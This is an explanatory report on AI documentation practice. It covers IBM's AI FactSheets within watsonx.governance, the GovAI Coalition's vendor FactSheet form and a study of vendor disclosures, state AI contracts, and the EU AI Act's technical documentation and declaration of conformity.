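AI Factsheets is now a component of watsonx.governance, IBM's software for overseeing AI. According to the product's documentation page, *AI Factsheets*, IBM stopped supporting stand-alone use with version 5.3.0, released in December 2025. Customers who were using it alone have to move to watsonx.governance, and IBM will remove the stand-alone option in an upcoming release. However, the same page still describes stand-alone installation as a choice.

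The AI Factsheets component is still available. *What's New in IBM Software Hub 5.4* (Karishma, 2026) announced version 5.4 of the wider platform, which came out in June 2026. IBM lists only fixes for AI Factsheets in that release. It added new features to other parts of watsonx.governance, including records for the tools that AI agents use.

### What software can and can't record

The software deals fairly well with the problem of forgetting. IBM says that once a customer registers a model, its factsheet updates automatically whenever someone changes, tests or deploys the model. It says the facts collected include the source of the training data, deployment details, and results for quality, fairness and drift. But the software covers only models that the customer chooses to track, and in a notebook it starts recording only after the data scientist switches it on. If the data scientist cleans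 the data before then, those steps could still go unrecorded.

People have to supply other facts, such as what the model is for and when not to use it. Hind and colleagues give the example of an EU checklist question about whether a system might unintentionally interfere with its users' decisions. Software can't answer this question by monitoring the model.

Software can check a model for fairness by comparing its results across groups, but someone has to decide which groups to monitor, and a developer who thinks bias isn't relevant may never do so. For questions that developers often mark as not applicable, Hind and colleagues suggested guiding them through a series of prompts, which seems more likely to work than a blank answer box.

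The product also departs from the original rule that suppliers can add to a FactSheet but never remove anything. IBM says the factsheet keeps only the most recent activity in each category. If a company evaluates a prompt template (a reusable set of instructions for a language model) before release and again in use, the second result overwrites the first. The factsheet is therefore a good guide to the system's current state, but an auditor who wants to know what the company knew before release would need an older copy. The company can keep one by exporting a report before the next evaluation.

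## Adoption outside IBM, in public purchasing and in law

IBM's idea reached public purchasing through the City of San José. According to the GovAI Coalition's *Government AI Coalition* page, city staff asked companies in 2023 how their products used data and protected privacy, and the companies hesitated to answer. Other public agencies had the same problem. About 50 of them met that November, and on 13 March 2024 they launched publicly as the GovAI Coalition, with a set of templates that included an AI FactSheet for vendors to complete. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), in an analysis co-written by someone who worked for San José, called the FactSheet and the coalition's standard contract clauses critical to reforming how governments buy AI.

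The GovAI Coalition grew quickly to 900 agencies, according to *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026), which also reported that San José's city council had approved turning the coalition into an independent nonprofit. But in August 2025, when the coalition had over 850 member agencies, its slides listed just over 50 FactSheets submitted by vendors (GovAI Coalition, 2025).

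### The GovAI form and IBM's template

When a San José city department wants to buy an AI system, the Digital Privacy Office first assesses the risk. Low-risk requests proceed without further review. For high-risk requests, the office carries out an impact assessment and requires the vendor to complete a FactSheet, which the cybersecurity and privacy teams review before testing begins. Agencies elsewhere can build the FactSheet into their purchasing rules or just use it in early conversations. The GovAI Coalition also asks vendors who join its registry to pledge to complete a FactSheet, and keep it current, for any AI system they intend to sell to government.

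In a footnote to the GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, the coalition calls its template "heavily inspired" by IBM's FactSheets project. Most of the headings match the ten-question template that IBM used for its model catalog, but the coalition made several changes:

| Subject | IBM's ten-question template | GovAI FactSheet |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, domain, inputs and outputs | Included | Included, with configuration options and default settings |
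| Training data | Included | Also whether the vendor obtained all of it legally and holds full licenses |
| Test data, performance and bias | Included | Included, plus how the user can monitor performance |
| Robustness | Included; IBM's sample answers cover attacks | How the system handles outliers |
| Dataset shift | Included | No specific question |
| Good and poor conditions | Included | Included, with the kinds of error the system can make, such as hallucinations |
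| Explanations | Included | Also whether affected people can understand the outcomes |
| Updates | — | How often they come, and whether the user can stay on the old version |
| Local and industry regulation | — | Included |
| Impact assessment | — | Six questions, on human override, management of bias, independent studies, reporting of problems, accessibility and responsible AI strategy |

The additions suit public buyers. A city may have to defend a system to residents who never chose to use it, so it needs to know whether staff can overrule the system and how people can report a bad decision. The question about licenses matters more now than in 2019, because many products rely on generative models whose developers collected training data from the web.

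The robustness question on the GovAI form is weaker than IBM's because it covers outliers, which are unusual inputs that may be innocent, but not deliberate attempts to fool the system, which IBM's researchers also asked about. A vendor could answer every question on the form without mentioning whether anyone had tried to attack its product, which is a serious gap for a chatbot that answers residents' questions.

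The coalition's sample answer shows how the change happened. The coalition adapted it from IBM's FactSheet for a model that classifies sounds, and under "Robustness" it kept IBM's results for the HopSkipJump attack. This attack starts with an input the model misclassifies and gradually moves it closer to one the model classifies correctly, while keeping it misclassified. The results are relevant to IBM's question but not to the coalition's. The sample also describes a web portal that reports the sound classifier's "impact on transit performance", wording that presumably came from another product's form.

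The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems*, another version of the form, omits the sample and the footnote about IBM and adds a question about data protection frameworks and security certificates. Agencies can also adapt the form. A March 2025 copy of Sacramento County's *AI Fact Sheet for Third Party Systems* keeps the credit to IBM and the sample, including the transit portal.

### What vendors disclosed

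The form got its first systematic test in April 2026, when *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) analysed 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted to the coalition by October 2025, some of them not public. Two researchers independently scored the answers from 1 to 3, using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US nonprofit, then settled their disagreements. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

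Vendors did best on intended use and its limits, where 16 of the 39 earned the top score. Twenty-two earned the lowest score on training data, 10 earned the middle score and seven earned the top score. Most vendors also earned the lowest score on governance, where some left fields blank or gave broken links.

The answers on training data show what these scores mean. One vendor with a lowest-scoring answer wrote only that it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images". A vendor of software for reviewing building permits did somewhat better by saying that it used past project files from municipal permitting departments, but it didn't name the municipalities, so a small desert town couldn't tell whether those files resembled its own. Even the top score didn't require much. The study's example of a top-scoring answer came from the vendor of an AI writing service, which said it trained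 on a random, anonymized sample of text from people with free accounts. That answer is specific about the source, but a city would still have to ask which languages and kinds of writing the sample covered.

Vendors' reporting on performance was worse. Of the 39 vendors, 21 reported no results, although 18 of those mentioned some metric. No vendor earned the top score. One with a middle score reported that its chatbot's answers were correct and to the point 79.5% of the time, against a target of 90%, but didn't explain how it had tested the chatbot. Others reported business results, such as a 70 to 90% cut in report-writing time. A police department or social services office would also want to know how many mistakes the faster reports contained.

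None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset. The IBM group had hoped that customers could check a supplier's results themselves, but a city cannot check a figure such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" because it does not have the test data.

The scores have limitations. The rubric wasn't designed for this form, so the researchers had to decide which of the form's questions matched each category. They also judged the answers as experts, not as typical purchasing staff. The vendors they studied had chosen to take part in a disclosure scheme. Vendors who stayed away might disclose even less, so the results could make the industry as a whole look more open than it is.

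### Why the answers were vague

Kuehnert and colleagues trace the vagueness to several causes, including marketing. The coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry, so a FactSheet may be the first thing a potential customer sees about a product. One vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its form. Some buyers encouraged this. A finance specialist for a small city told the researchers that they didn't care about the programming, only about how the product solved the problem.

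Vendors also worried that competitors could get anything they wrote to an agency, whether or not the coalition posted it, because public records laws let people request many government documents. They were most protective of their methods, including their prompts and how they had fine-tuned their models.

Some vendors didn't have the information, often because they build their products on another company's large model, such as GPT-4, and can't find out what data that company used. IBM's plan for suppliers to share FactSheets for their components faces the same problem. Several interviewees suggested that the form offer standard answers for common models. This would save work but wouldn't reveal anything the model's developer had kept secret.

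Finally, many agencies can't judge the answers. The coalition mainly checks whether a form is complete, not whether its answers are accurate or technically sound. Agencies often rely on security certificates such as SOC 2, which outside auditors issue, but there is no comparable certificate for bias or for how well a model suits a particular job. This weakens the economic argument that silence will count against a supplier. Buyers who can't tell a good answer from a vague one won't penalize the vague one, so the vendor has no reason to improve it.

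These causes explain some gaps better than others. A vendor that builds on GPT-4 may not know what data the model was trained on, but it can still test its own product. Protecting trade secrets is a poor reason to withhold an error rate, though a good one to withhold a prompt. Vendors that leave out performance results are therefore more likely to have skipped proper tests, disliked the results, or never had a customer who insisted on seeing them. The researchers can't tell which of these explanations applies because they looked only at what vendors wrote.

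### A conversation starter or a condition of sale

Kuehnert and colleagues think that agencies and vendors get the most out of a FactSheet when they use it to start a conversation. A privacy specialist at one city described a vendor who felt safe giving imperfect answers because it knew the questions weren't a "gotcha". The two sides could then work on the problems together. Even a poor answer can help by giving the agency something to follow up on. When a vendor writes that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process", the agency can ask who the reviewers are and what they check.

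The researchers therefore advise the coalition, which has considered a badge for vendors with good forms, not to certify quality on the basis of FactSheets alone. They suggest that agencies share their experiences of products, and that local governments combine the forms with independent audits, trial deployments and their own tests. In *New research*, on TechBetter, Ravit Dotan, one of the study's authors, similarly advises vendors not to treat the form as a brochure, but to say enough to show that they would be good to work with.

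The advice is sensible, but the evidence that dialogue helps is weaker than the evidence for the gaps. The evidence for dialogue comes from interviews with people who were active in the coalition. The researchers, who worked with the coalition's leaders, didn't track whether agencies learned more in later conversations or bought better systems as a result. A vendor's answers to one city in a meeting also don't help the next city, and residents may never hear them.

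Kim and Kesari want states to make fact sheets a condition of winning or renewing an AI contract, with an update whenever the vendor retrains the model. They classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah, and found that 5.3% dealt with transparency and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. Their main cautionary example is MiDAS, which Michigan used to detect unemployment fraud. Between 2013 and 2015 it led to false accusations against more than 34,000 people, and Kim and Kesari give its false-positive rate as 93%. The contract had no meaningful provisions for testing bias or auditing performance.

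A compulsory form would stop vendors from leaving answers blank, but not from giving vague ones such as "high accuracy". If Michigan's supplier had written that, the form would have changed nothing. The proposal's "no test, no renewal" principle is more useful because it lets the agency compare the vendor's claims with how the system has performed. The vendor also risks losing the renewal, a risk it doesn't face with a voluntary form.

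### The EU's declaration of conformity

The European Union's AI Act makes documentation compulsory for high-risk AI systems, which include many systems used in hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The Act also uses a supplier's declaration of conformity in the ordinary sense of a formal statement that a product meets specified requirements, which IBM's FactSheet never became.

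Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market under its own name) must write technical documentation before selling the system. Annex IV lists the contents, many of which resemble those of a FactSheet, including the intended purpose, the main design choices, the origin of the training data and how the provider cleaned it, the metrics, and the system's accuracy for specific groups of people. Annex IV also uses the word "datasheets" for the descriptions of training data. Unlike the GovAI form, it requires a description of cybersecurity measures, a risk management system, a plan for monitoring the system after sale, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. A provider that named a metric without giving a result would not meet these requirements.

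The provider must then show that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the listed uses, it can do this without an outside body, under the procedure in Annex VI. It checks its own quality management system, examines the technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that the design process and monitoring plan match the documentation. The main exception is biometric systems, such as those for remote identification. Their providers can assess their own systems only if they have applied official standards or specifications in full. Otherwise they must go to a notified body, an independent organization designated by a member state. AI that forms part of a product such as a medical device goes through that product's existing procedure, which may also involve a notified body.

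After the assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity. Annex V requires the declaration to identify the system and the provider, state that the provider issues it under its sole responsibility and that the system conforms to the Act, and cite any standards used. The provider must keep the declaration and the documentation for ten years. This closely resembles the car maker's declaration about its brakes, because the EU took the declaration from its own product law. A 2008 decision on the marketing of products contained a model declaration ten years before the IBM preprint. IBM drew on the same tradition, so the resemblance is not evidence that FactSheets influenced the Act.

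The Act also lets regulators see more than customers can. Regulators can demand the full technical documentation, but the provider doesn't have to publish it, so it has less reason to fear that competitors will read it. Customers get instructions for use, which must cover the intended purpose, the level of accuracy, known risks and the human oversight the system needs. For a buyer, these instructions are the closest thing in the Act to a FactSheet. This might produce franker documents than the GovAI registry does, but only if regulators read them, and a provider that assesses itself may never have to show its documentation to anyone.

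None of this has been fully tested yet. The Act applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026). An amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules for stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028.

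One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready, which was also the main obstacle to IBM's proposal in 2018. Without them, a provider can still declare conformity with the Act itself. But the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so each provider has to decide what that means for its own product.

### What AI developers publish

Developers of leading models have mostly settled on other formats. By 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing system cards with their major models, and Google was publishing model cards. IBM itself was releasing its Granite language models with model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Like FactSheets, system cards can cover the safeguards around a model as well as the model, and they often report attempts to attack it. But each developer chooses most of its own tests and headings.
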